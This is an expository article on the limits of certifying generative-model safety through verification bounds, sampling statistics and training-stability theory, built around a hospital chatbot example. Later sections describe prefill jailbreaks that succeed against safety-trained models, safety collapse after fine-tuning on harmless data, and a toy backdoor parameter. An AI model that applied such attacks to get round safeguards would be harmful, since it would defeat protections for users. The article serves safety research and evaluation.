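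One game is a slippery four-by-four grid of ice with holes in it. Four of the five small models fall into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a program trained by trial and error on that game. The fifth, a Mistral model, is correctly certified as never falling in, but it also never reaches the goal, because it can reach only four positions and the goal is at least six moves from the start.

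These proofs also need a complete description of the environment. A grid game has one, but the hospital has no list of every state its patients might be in when they write to the chatbot, or of how they would react to each reply.

### Lower bounds on harm

BEAVER explores the most likely leaf first, which is inefficient when harmful responses are rare because the search spends its time on ordinary ones. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree specifically for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. If the method counts each response only once, this sum can't exceed the true probability of harm.

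The search can therefore use even an unreliable hint about where to look. Nazeri and colleagues take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the network's internal vectors over each group, and use the difference between the averages as a "harmful direction". The search then prioritises partial responses that are fairly probable and whose internal vectors point in that direction. A poor direction makes the bound lower than it needs to be, but the bound still holds.

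To count each harmful response only once, an implementation should remove it from the tree after adding its probability. The pseudocode in Nazeri and colleagues' paper omits this step, so a literal implementation could pick the same response again, extend it by a token and add its probability a second time, which would make the bound unsound.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an oracle checked its responses for the names of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, the search proved that the probability of a harmful response is at least about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses and gave only a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for that probability. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked a more innocent version of the question, the search gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100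 trillion.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If a developer has promised at most one harmful response in 10 million to this prompt, a proven lower bound of 4 in 10 million shows that the model exceeds that limit. Zero is a valid lower bound for every model, and a small lower bound might mean either that harm is rare or that the search missed harmful responses. After both calculations, the true probability for Llama could still be 4 in 10 million or 5%.

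Nazeri and colleagues found harmful responses and conclude that the model cannot be certified as safe. This is right if safety means that harmful responses have a probability of exactly zero, but no search is needed to show it, because softmax sampling gives every response a nonzero probability. Under any other standard, certification depends on how high a probability of harm the standard allows.

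Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 200 combinations of model and prompt. With the risk threshold at 10%, it certified 51 as risky and, as expected, none as safe, while BEAVER certified 92 as risky. The comparison is a little unfair because Nazeri and colleagues' method is meant for probabilities far below 10%.

### Bounds from random samples

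Someone who can accept a small chance of error has a much cheaper way to get an upper bound on harm. Draw n independent responses and count the failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, then gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the count. For a one-sided bound with 95% confidence, "compatible" means that a count this low would occur at least 5% of the time. With no failures, the bound p solves

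(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 responses without a failure, the upper bound is 0.3%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower bound and would give 0.37%. The one-sided bound is close to 3/n for n responses, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million responses without a failure.

Sampling scales far better than BEAVER with the length of the response. A thousand responses of 500 tokens take 500,000 forward passes, whether there are a million possible responses or 10²³. Sampling also works on a model behind an API, while BEAVER requires the next-token probabilities. For answers of ordinary length from an unrestricted model, sampling is the only one of these methods that can support a reassuring claim.

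A supplier who tests 20 models on 1,000 responses each should expect one model to show no failures, even if every model has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Picking that model and advertising "below 0.3%, with 95% confidence" would be misleading, although the calculation for that test is correct.

Clopper–Pearson bounds also help to interpret BEAVER's best-known result, that on the toxicity task it certifies as risky up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling verifier does. On secure code the ratio is 1.2, and on privacy the verdicts are almost the same, though sampling needs 13 times as many forward passes. The sampling verifier in this comparison is unusual. It draws responses at random, but to avoid any chance of error it adds up only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn. Twenty different toxic replies with a probability of one in a million each would move its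 bound by only 0.00002.

Ordinary statistical methods would support a much stronger conclusion from the same sample. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for 78 responses of 32 tokens. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved that on average at least 68% of the response probability is toxic. A typical sample of 78 would therefore contain about 53 toxic replies, and the Clopper–Pearson method would put the true rate above one half with 95% confidence, far above the 10% needed to call a prompt risky. On such prompts, BEAVER removes the 5% chance of error but doesn't reveal dangers that sampling would have missed.

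### From one prompt to many

Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt, but the hospital's patients will send thousands of different ones. To cover them, the supplier bases its statistical claim on a sample of last month's conversations, which bounds the average failure rate over prompts and responses together.

An average failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand fails every time. In the second case, anyone who learns a failing prompt can get an address whenever they like.

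Wadhwa and colleagues separate the two by proving a verdict for each sampled prompt and then using Clopper–Pearson to estimate the share of all prompts that are risky. Besides the privacy result of at least 42% for every model, they find that at least 27% of the secure-code prompts are risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. On toxicity, the share is at least 14% for Qwen3-4B and at least 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Each figure carries 95% confidence. The upper ends of these intervals don't limit how large the true share could be, because the calculation counts every unresolved prompt as not risky.

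The prompts come from a program that combines 32 or 50 basic requests with randomly assembled jailbreak instructions. It produced 10,000 prompts for privacy, 4,096 for secure code and 5,000 for toxicity, and the certificates cover only prompts from these collections. The collections are small enough to check in full instead of sampling, which is impossible for the prompts that real users will write. At the reported average of 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt, checking all 10,000 would take a little over an hour per model and would remove the need for a confidence level.

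Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to give a guarantee about the next one. Suppose a hospital has 999 past questions and a way to recognise a correct reply. For each question, it samples responses from the model until a correct one appears and notes how many it needed. It then takes the 950th smallest of these 999 numbers, which might be 12. If it now samples 12 responses to a new question, at least one of them will be correct with a probability of at least 95%. The proof applies to any model and assumes only that the 1,000 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely, so the new question is no more likely to be a hard one than any of the others. But the 95% is an average over questions, so the method could succeed on every question about opening hours and fail on every question about drug doses. It also doesn't show which of the 12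 responses is correct.

Other researchers give up the guarantee to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. According to Nazeri and colleagues, Rico Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with unsafe versions of a model. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in ten under the unsafe version. It will soon turn up in samples from the unsafe version, and the researchers then divide its weight by 100,000. The estimate is right on average, but a finite sample can badly underestimate the risk if the real model produces kinds of harmful responses that the unsafe version rarely produces.

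Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, and separately Erik Jones and colleagues, estimate how often prompts drawn from a dataset lead to rare outputs. One way is to extrapolate from smaller tests. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts produces a certain output with a probability of one in 10 million, the worst of 10,000 with one in a million, and the worst of 100,000 with one in 100,000. If the trend continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce it with a probability of one in 1,000. A developer could use such a forecast to find a problem that would not appear in any test small enough to run. The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the trend holds well beyond the data. Nazeri and colleagues point out that these methods offer no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that makes the model misbehave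 every time, a test with 100,000 prompts will probably not include it, and the developer could not detect it from the trend.

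## What do stability results about gradient training prove?

The certificates discussed so far apply to a network whose parameters are fixed. A separate body of theory covers training, when the parameters are still changing. The supplier's claim to the hospital that small enough steps kept the training loss from ever rising is about training. The mathematics behind such claims comes from the study of whether a moving object in a dynamical system, such as a pendulum or a planet, stays near some point or settles there.

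### The loss as a Lyapunov function

Put all of a network's parameters into one long list w, and let L(w) be the training loss. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes steps in the opposite direction. Gradient flow is the idealised version with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move continuously:

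dw/dt = −∇L(w)

A rest point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, so a flow that starts there stays there. It is stable if, for any chosen distance, the flow stays within that distance of the point whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the flow also converges to the point whenever it starts close enough.

In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove stability without working out the path. It requires a quantity that never increases along the path and is lowest at the rest point, now called a Lyapunov function. (Engineers also use Lyapunov functions to verify machines that a neural network steers, but there the moving point is the state of the machine.) For gradient flow, the loss itself will do. By the chain rule,

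dL/dt = ∇L(w) · dw/dt = −‖∇L(w)‖² ≤ 0

so the loss falls everywhere except at rest points. Since it also can't drop below zero, it must approach some limit, as *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (2022) points out.

The limit need not be a low loss. Take a loss with a single parameter,

L(w) = 3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32

whose slope is 12w(w − 1)(w + 2). From any positive start, gradient flow ends at w = 1, where the loss is 27. From any negative start, it ends at w = −2, where the loss is 0. In the terms of Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, w = 1 is a local minimum, the lowest point in its neighbourhood, and w = −2 is the global minimum. Both are asymptotically stable, so a proof of stability does not tell us which of them training will reach.

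The third rest point, w = 0, is unstable, and training stays there only if it starts at exactly 0. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends this to many parameters. If the loss curves downwards in some direction at every rest point that isn't a local minimum, and the steps are small enough, training from a random start has zero probability of ending at any of those points. The result doesn't determine which minimum training finds.

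The parameters may also never settle. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes two ways this can happen. The parameters can diverge to infinity, or they can keep moving forever among a continuous set of points where the gradient is zero. The first can happen in language models. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and gives the correct next token a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its loss, log(1 + e⁻ʷ), falls as w grows and has no minimum, so training increases w without limit.

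The Łojasiewicz inequality rules out the second problem. It requires that, near the set the path approaches,

‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ c (L(w) − L*)^θ

where L* is the limit of the loss, c is positive and θ is less than 1. The slope then can't fade too quickly while the loss still has some way to fall. If the inequality holds from the starting point onwards, the path has a length of at most (L(start) − L*)^(1−θ) / (c(1 − θ)), and a path of finite length has to end somewhere. Every analytic function satisfies the inequality near each of its rest points. (A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, which excludes the ReLU because of its corner.) For an analytic loss, it is therefore enough to prove that the path stays bounded. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives such a convergence result for networks with no nonlinear function between the layers,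 and *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for linear convolutional networks.

A local minimum of a ReLU network's loss can be stable under gradient training, but it is not asymptotically stable. Doubling the parameters that feed into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged, so minima come in continuous families. A small push along the family moves the parameters to another minimum, and training does not bring them back. If the loss is not analytic, a local minimum that is not isolated may even be unstable, according to *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022). *From Combinatorics to Geometry* (2023) warns that standard references contain mistakes on this point.

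### Steps of finite size

Computers can't take infinitely small steps. Gradient descent with step size η replaces w by w − η∇L(w). For a quadratic loss with curvature λ, L(w) = λw²/2, the gradient is λw, and each step gives

next w = (1 − ηλ) w

The parameter converges to the minimum at 0 if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means that η must be below 2/λ. With η = 0.1, the curvature must be below 20. A curvature of 15 multiplies w by −0.5 at every step, and a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5:

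| Step | w (λ = 15) | Loss | w (λ = 25) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.88 | −1.5 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 2.25 | 63.3 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.12 | −3.375 | 142.4 |

Gradient flow converges for both curvatures. The divergence comes from the step size, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. One direction that is too sharp is enough to make gradient descent diverge on a quadratic loss. For other losses, suppose the curvature is never larger than β in any direction. Then

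L(next w) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2) ‖∇L(w)‖²

and if η is below 2/β, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. This is the theorem behind the supplier's claim, and "small enough" means below 2/β.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, checked whether real networks meet this condition. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set. In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the sharpness threshold was 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The parameters then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as in the right half of the table above. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

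The loss soon started falling again, with frequent small rises, whereas on a quadratic loss the swings would have kept growing. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven small architectures, three standard image classifiers and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after the sharpness had levelled off, and the sharpness immediately started to climb again.

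Smaller steps would avoid the edge, but training would take far longer. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG classifier with a close approximation of gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold throughout, η would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with the 329 it took with η = 0.16. At the step sizes people would choose, the premise of the descent theorem therefore fails, and so does its conclusion, since some steps raise the loss.

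Language models are trained on minibatches, which are small random samples of the data, and usually with more elaborate optimisers. Cohen and colleagues note that with minibatches the sharpness doesn't always settle and no formula predicts its level, although larger steps and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness.

Later work has explained why full-batch training doesn't diverge. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) credits a 2023 paper with a proof that the cubic terms of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out, bring the sharpness back down. For example, the loss L(x, y) = yx²/2 has curvature y in the x direction and slope x²/2 in the y direction, so large swings in x push y down. With η = 0.1 and a starting point of x = 1 and y = 22, the swings in x grow to 3.3 over nine steps. By then y has dropped to 19.8, just below the threshold of 20, and the swings begin to shrink.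 In a real network, the sharpness then tends to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* also derives the threshold without a quadratic approximation, by comparing successive steps. With one parameter, each step equals the previous one multiplied by 1 − ηr, where r is the change in the loss's slope over the previous step divided by the change in the parameter. The steps grow if r exceeds 2/η, whatever the shape of the loss.

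There are proofs for simplified losses that training converges at the edge. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function and proved why its sharpness ends up just below 2/η. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) instead derives an equation for the training path averaged over its oscillations. The equation predicts long stretches of training accurately, but solving it is feasible only for small networks on small datasets, and it may not work well for ReLU networks.

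The threshold depends on the optimiser. For standard momentum, which carries over a fraction β of each step to the next, Cohen and colleagues give a threshold of (2 + 2β)/η. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, that is 380 instead of 200. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) collects similar corrections for batch size and for optimisers that rescale the gradient. The corrected formulas are not always right. In *The Road Taken* (2026), AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts its steps to past gradients, levelled off at 1.4 times the predicted threshold with η = 0.01 and at 21 times with η = 0.1.

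### Two networks training against each other

Researchers also applied stability theory to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are mostly used for images. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network scores images, giving higher scores to those that look fake. Both train at the same time on one objective, which the generator is trained to lower and the discriminator to raise. The objective therefore isn't guaranteed to fall during training, so it can't serve as a Lyapunov function.

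Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that gradient flow still converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough, and that the distance shrinks exponentially. They need four assumptions:

- At the equilibrium, the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and the discriminator gives every real image a score of zero.
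- The function f that converts scores into the objective curves downwards at zero and has a nonzero slope there. (The Wasserstein GAN uses a straight line for f, and it can circle an equilibrium for ever.)
- Moving either network away from the equilibrium has an effect that second derivatives can detect, unless the move leads to another equilibrium.
- Every generator near the equilibrium produces outputs from exactly the same set as the real data.

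They stress that the theorem describes only what happens near an equilibrium and does not show that one exists.

The last assumption is hard to meet, because real photographs fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values, and a slightly wrong generator produces images just outside it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed what can go wrong with a tiny example, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data are the number 0. The generator always outputs its single parameter θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx, where ψ is its single parameter. With the usual f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the objective is f(ψθ) plus a constant, and gradient flow gives

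dθ/dt = −ψ f′(ψθ),  dψ/dt = θ f′(ψθ)

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. If training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the discriminator learns to give positive numbers a high score, which drives θ down towards 0. But by the time θ reaches 0, ψ has grown to 1, so the generator overshoots into negative numbers. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the process repeats from the negative side.

The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is −2θψf′ + 2ψθf′ = 0, so the pair (θ, ψ) moves around a circle forever. The eigenvalues of the system at the equilibrium, ±f′(0)i = ±0.5i, also show this. Their real part, which is the rate at which the distance from the equilibrium grows or shrinks, is zero, and their imaginary part is the speed of rotation. The equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense, because a pair that starts close stays close, but training never converges to it.

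With finite steps, the networks spiral away from the equilibrium if both update at once. Each step of size h near the equilibrium multiplies their distance from it by about √(1 + 0.25h²). With h = 0.1, the distance is about 3.5 times as large after 1,000 steps. A smaller step size slows the spiral but can't reverse it.

Mescheder and colleagues found that a gradient penalty fixes this. It charges the discriminator for steep scores, which for the Dirac-GAN means subtracting γψ²/2 from its objective. The eigenvalues become

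−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

With γ = 0.6, the eigenvalues are −0.3 ± 0.4i. The pair still rotates, but the distance now shrinks roughly like e^(−0.3t), to about a twentieth after 10 units of time. With γ = 1, both eigenvalues are −0.5 and the rotation disappears.

For GANs in general, stability results prove that training with a gradient penalty and small enough step sizes makes the parameters of both networks converge to a set of equivalent equilibria if they start close enough to one. The proof doesn't require nearby generators to produce outputs from the same set as the data. The theorem doesn't establish how close the parameters must start, or whether training from a random start ever gets that close. It also assumes, rather than proves, that the generator at the equilibrium reproduces the training data.

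In their experiments, the penalty made it possible to train on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while training without it soon collapsed to a narrow range of images. But convergence near an equilibrium is a poor predictor of practical success. WGAN-GP, an earlier method with a different penalty, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN, yet people have used it successfully to generate images.

### Algorithmic stability

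In learning theory, a training procedure is also called "stable" if it produces nearly the same model when one training example changes. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, used this property to bound the gap between training loss and loss on new examples.

Let A be a training procedure, and let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in a single example. The procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every example z,

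average of [loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(S′) on z] ≤ ε

where the average is over the randomness in training. For a procedure with this property, the expected training loss and the expected loss on new examples from the same source differ by at most ε. The proof swaps one training example for a new one. Both come from the same source, so the only thing that distinguishes them is that the model trained on one of them, and by the definition this changes the loss by at most ε.

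To find ε for gradient descent on single, randomly chosen examples, Hardt and colleagues follow two copies of a model, one training on S and the other on S′, with the same random choices. Suppose the loss on each example has a slope of at most G and a curvature of at most β, and is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If the step sizes are at most 2/β, a step on a shared example never moves the copies further apart, for the same reason that 1 − ηλ stays between −1 and 1 in the quadratic case. A step on the example that differs adds at most 2αₜG to the distance, where αₜ is the size of step t. With n examples, this happens with probability 1/n at each step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by the slope gives

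ε ≤ (2G²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

With a million examples, G = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and at most 0.2 after ten. This growth is the reason for the advice to train faster in the paper's title.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, and two copies can drift apart even on shared examples. Hardt and colleagues have a bound for this case too, if the loss stays between 0 and 1 and the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t:

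ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) × T^(βc/(βc+1))

The constant c makes a large difference. With β = 100, G = 1, a million examples and a million steps, choosing c = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.0003, but the step sizes add up to at most 0.144, so training can't lower the loss on any example by more than 0.144. With c = 1, training can move the parameters much further, but the bound rises to 0.89, which is hardly informative for a loss that never exceeds 1. The usual loss for language models has no upper limit, so it doesn't meet the assumptions without modification.

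A small gap also doesn't mean a small loss. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly stable, with ε = 0, but that network may be useless.

The table lists what each result establishes, and none of the conclusions limits how likely a particular output is.

| Result | What is stable | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as Lyapunov function | Parameters near an isolated minimum | Gradient flow, smooth loss | The loss never rises, and parameters that start near the minimum stay near it |
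| Łojasiewicz argument | The path of the parameters | Gradient flow, analytic loss, bounded path | The parameters converge to one rest point, which may have a high loss |
| Descent theorem | The training loss | Curvature always below 2/η | No step raises the loss |
| Edge of stability (observed) | The sharpness, which hovers near 2/η | Full-batch gradient descent with a practical step size | The loss falls in the long run, but some steps raise it |
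| GAN without penalty | Both networks near an equilibrium | A generator that matches the data there, curvature conditions, nearby generators that cover the same set as the data | Gradient flow converges from a close enough start |
| GAN with gradient penalty | Both networks near a set of equilibria | A generator that matches the data there, regularity conditions, small steps | Training converges from a close enough start |
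| Algorithmic stability | The trained model's loss when one training example changes | Independent examples from one source, limits on slope, curvature and step sizes | Expected training and test loss differ by at most ε |

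## Why does stable training not certify a generative model's behaviour?

A supplier could try to use a stability theorem to reassure the hospital about its chatbot. The argument might go like this:

1. Training converged, so the parameters have settled.
2. At these parameters, the loss is low.
3. A model with a low loss behaves well.
4. Therefore the chatbot will behave well.

The stability theorems support only the first step. The second step can fail because training can settle at a minimum with a high loss, but the supplier can check this by measuring the loss. Even if both steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow.

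### Settled parameters, unsettled text

Take a chatbot with a single parameter w. When someone asks where Dr Osei lives, it gives the address with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and otherwise refuses. In the training data, 3% of the replies to this question contain the address, so the average loss is

L(w) = −0.03 log p − 0.97 log(1 − p)

This loss is convex and its curvature never exceeds ¼, so any step size below 8 satisfies the descent theorem. Gradient descent then converges from every starting point to the only minimum, where p = 0.03. Training is stable and reaches the lowest possible loss, but the chatbot still gives out the address in 3 of every 100 replies.

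The convergence proof concerns the parameters w during training. Once the hospital deploys the chatbot, w stays fixed while the chatbot generates text one token at a time. A tiny difference in w can change that text substantially. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the scores for "Yes" and "No" are 2.000 and 1.999. If the sampler always picks the top token, one more training step that lowers the "Yes" score by 0.002 reverses the advice, even though the parameters had already converged by any practical standard.

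In *Stability as a Liability*, Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a theorem that connects stable training to the text a model produces. They assume that the parameters stay bounded, the gradient shrinks to zero, the curvature is limited, and the model can reproduce the distribution of its training data exactly. They conclude that the model eventually gives nearly all its probability to responses from the training set, which they call mode collapse.

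The proof treats the loss as convex in the parameters, which would make every rest point a global minimum. Meng and colleagues infer this from the fact that the model's probabilities are differentiable, but differentiable functions can have several minima. They also use the squared gradient divided by 2β, where β is the largest curvature, as an upper limit on how far the loss is from its minimum, but for a convex loss it is a lower limit. Even if the proof were valid, it would show that the model memorises its training data, not that it produces repetitive text. A model at the global minimum would produce each training response as often as it occurs in the data. It could not leave any out, because giving a training response zero probability would make the loss infinite.

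Meng and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and added a feedback controller of adjustable strength to stabilise training. Without the controller, high-frequency words made up 22–28% of the output. At strength 0.05 the share was 56–68%, and at strength 0.2 it was 100% for all six models. They report that the training loss converged smoothly at every strength. So training loss can converge smoothly even when the model produces only high-frequency words.

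Training also converged without the controller and produced the most varied text, so the experiment doesn't show that stability caused the damage. The damage may come from the controller's two random components, one that switches off parts of the network and one that disturbs the parameter updates. In one model at strength 0.05, removing the first component lowered the share of common words from 61.2% to 43.2%, and removing the second lowered it to 38.7%.

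### A rare fault barely moves the average

Suppose the hospital's chatbot matches an ideal one that never reveals an address, except that on a certain prompt it leaks an address with probability q. Its expected loss on the ideal chatbot's replies to that prompt is then higher by −log(1 − q) nats, the unit of loss used with natural logarithms. The increase is 0.03 nats for a 3% chance of a leak, 0.69 nats for a 50% chance, and 10 nats for a 99.995% chance.

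If one prompt in a million has this 10-nat fault, the mean loss rises by 0.00001. Suppose the loss varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The average over n prompts then has a random error of about 1/√n, so the supplier would need 10 billion prompts just to make the error as small as the effect. Looking for leaks directly takes far fewer prompts, because three million random prompts have a 95% chance of including one with the fault. Algorithmic stability doesn't help either, because in the earlier example with a million training examples, it limited the gap between training and test loss only to 0.02, which is 2,000 times the effect of this fault.

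A low average loss limits how common severe faults can be. The expected extra loss on a prompt, compared with the ideal chatbot, is never negative. If it averages 0.01 nats across prompts, it can reach 10 nats or more on at most one prompt in 1,000, and the chatbot can leak half the time or more on at most 1.4% of prompts. But to use this limit, the supplier would have to know the ideal chatbot's loss, because a measured loss of 2 nats per token might come entirely from the natural unpredictability of language or might include a serious fault.

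### Many models fit the same data

Consider the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + c · ReLU(x − 1)

and two training examples: the output should be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The network fits both perfectly for every value of c, because the second term is zero at both inputs. For the same reason the gradient for c is zero, so training leaves c wherever it started. At x = 2 the output is 2 + c, which could be anything. A dishonest supplier could even choose c deliberately, as a simple backdoor.

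Safety training leaves a similar gap. Most of its example refusals begin with words such as "I cannot", so a model can fit them without learning what to do when a response to a harmful request already begins with "Sure, here is". In a prefill attack, the attacker writes those first words and the model continues from them.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training using the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of two models' next-token probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. On harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first positions of the response to about 0.5 at later ones. A prefill of four tokens succeeded in 47.5% of cases.

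They then lowered the scores of tokens that the original model favoured more than the trained one did. This kept the divergence between 6 and 10 throughout the response, and the attack's success rate dropped to 0.2%. Most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two points. The results cover only one model and one kind of attack, and part of the divergence is stylistic, since the tokens that the original model most often favoured were punctuation, formatting and common words.

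*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) proposes an explanation. If a model gives a training token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The slope is −0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 but only −0.01 for one with probability 0.99, so the model learns almost nothing from the second token. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable even for a model without safety training, so most of the learning happens on the first few tokens.

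The theorem assumes that the gradient of the scores has size at most C and that, from some position onwards, the original model gives every next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of safety training, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at those positions is then smaller than C√(2ε), which is about 0.14C for ε = 0.01.

Lyu and colleagues tested the first assumption on two Llama models with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues describe the level as around 0.5 and present the result as support for a softer version of the assumption. With ε = 0.5, the theorem limits the gradient to C, which adds no information because the softmax formula alone keeps it below C/2. A token with probability 0.5 also has a slope of −0.5, about half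 the maximum. The mechanism probably contributes to the pattern, but the theorem doesn't establish that the mechanism explains it.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often take a model that has been through safety training and fine-tune it on their own data. The fine-tuning loss measures how well the model predicts those data and doesn't measure whether it still refuses harmful requests. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. "Full" fine-tuning changes all the parameters, while LoRA trains a small addition to them. The table gives five of the datasets:

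| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chats | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

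Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen almost as harmful as fine-tuning on bad medical advice did, but had little effect on Llama. Two of Llama's LoRA harmfulness scores fell slightly, from 1.11 before fine-tuning to 1.10, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

They also derive a law for how quickly refusals deteriorate. A model with two parameters shows the idea. Refusals depend only on s, and moving s away from 0 damages them by λs²/2, where λ is large. Fine-tuning has the loss −a − as and starts from a = s = 0. At the start, it pushes only on a, so it looks safe. But gradient flow gives

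da/dt = 1 + s,  ds/dt = a

As a grows, it starts to push s as well. Early on, a is about t, s is about t²/2, and the damage is about λt⁴/8. With λ = 100, the damage is 0.001 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so a test early in fine-tuning would find almost nothing wrong, but by t = 0.4 the damage is 0.33.

For a general model, Springer and colleagues assume that fine-tuning follows gradient flow and starts from a model that is already optimal at the safety behaviour. They also assume that the behaviour is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space, that the fine-tuning gradient is initially almost perpendicular to those directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. They conclude that early in fine-tuning, the damage to the safety behaviour grows at least in proportion to t⁴, where t is the fine-tuning time.

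These conditions aren't sufficient for the t⁴ law. The proof drops an error term that is cubic in the distance the parameters have moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the dropped term can be as large as the t⁴ term. In the two-parameter model, suppose refusals depend on s − a²/2 instead of s. All three conditions still hold at the start, with the same λ, but the path runs almost exactly along the curve s = a²/2, where refusals don't change. The damage at t = 0.4 is 0.0005 instead of 0.33, and it grows like t⁸. Rotation of the sensitive directions along the path removes the t⁴ term in this example, although Springer and colleagues say it affects only constants and lower-order terms. The law needs a further assumption to exclude such cases.

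The experiments compare models before and after fine-tuning but don't track the damage over time, so they don't test the law. They do support the condition that few directions matter. In a compressed estimate based on 100 safe responses, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in these directions. For full fine-tuning, this distance separated most harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship.

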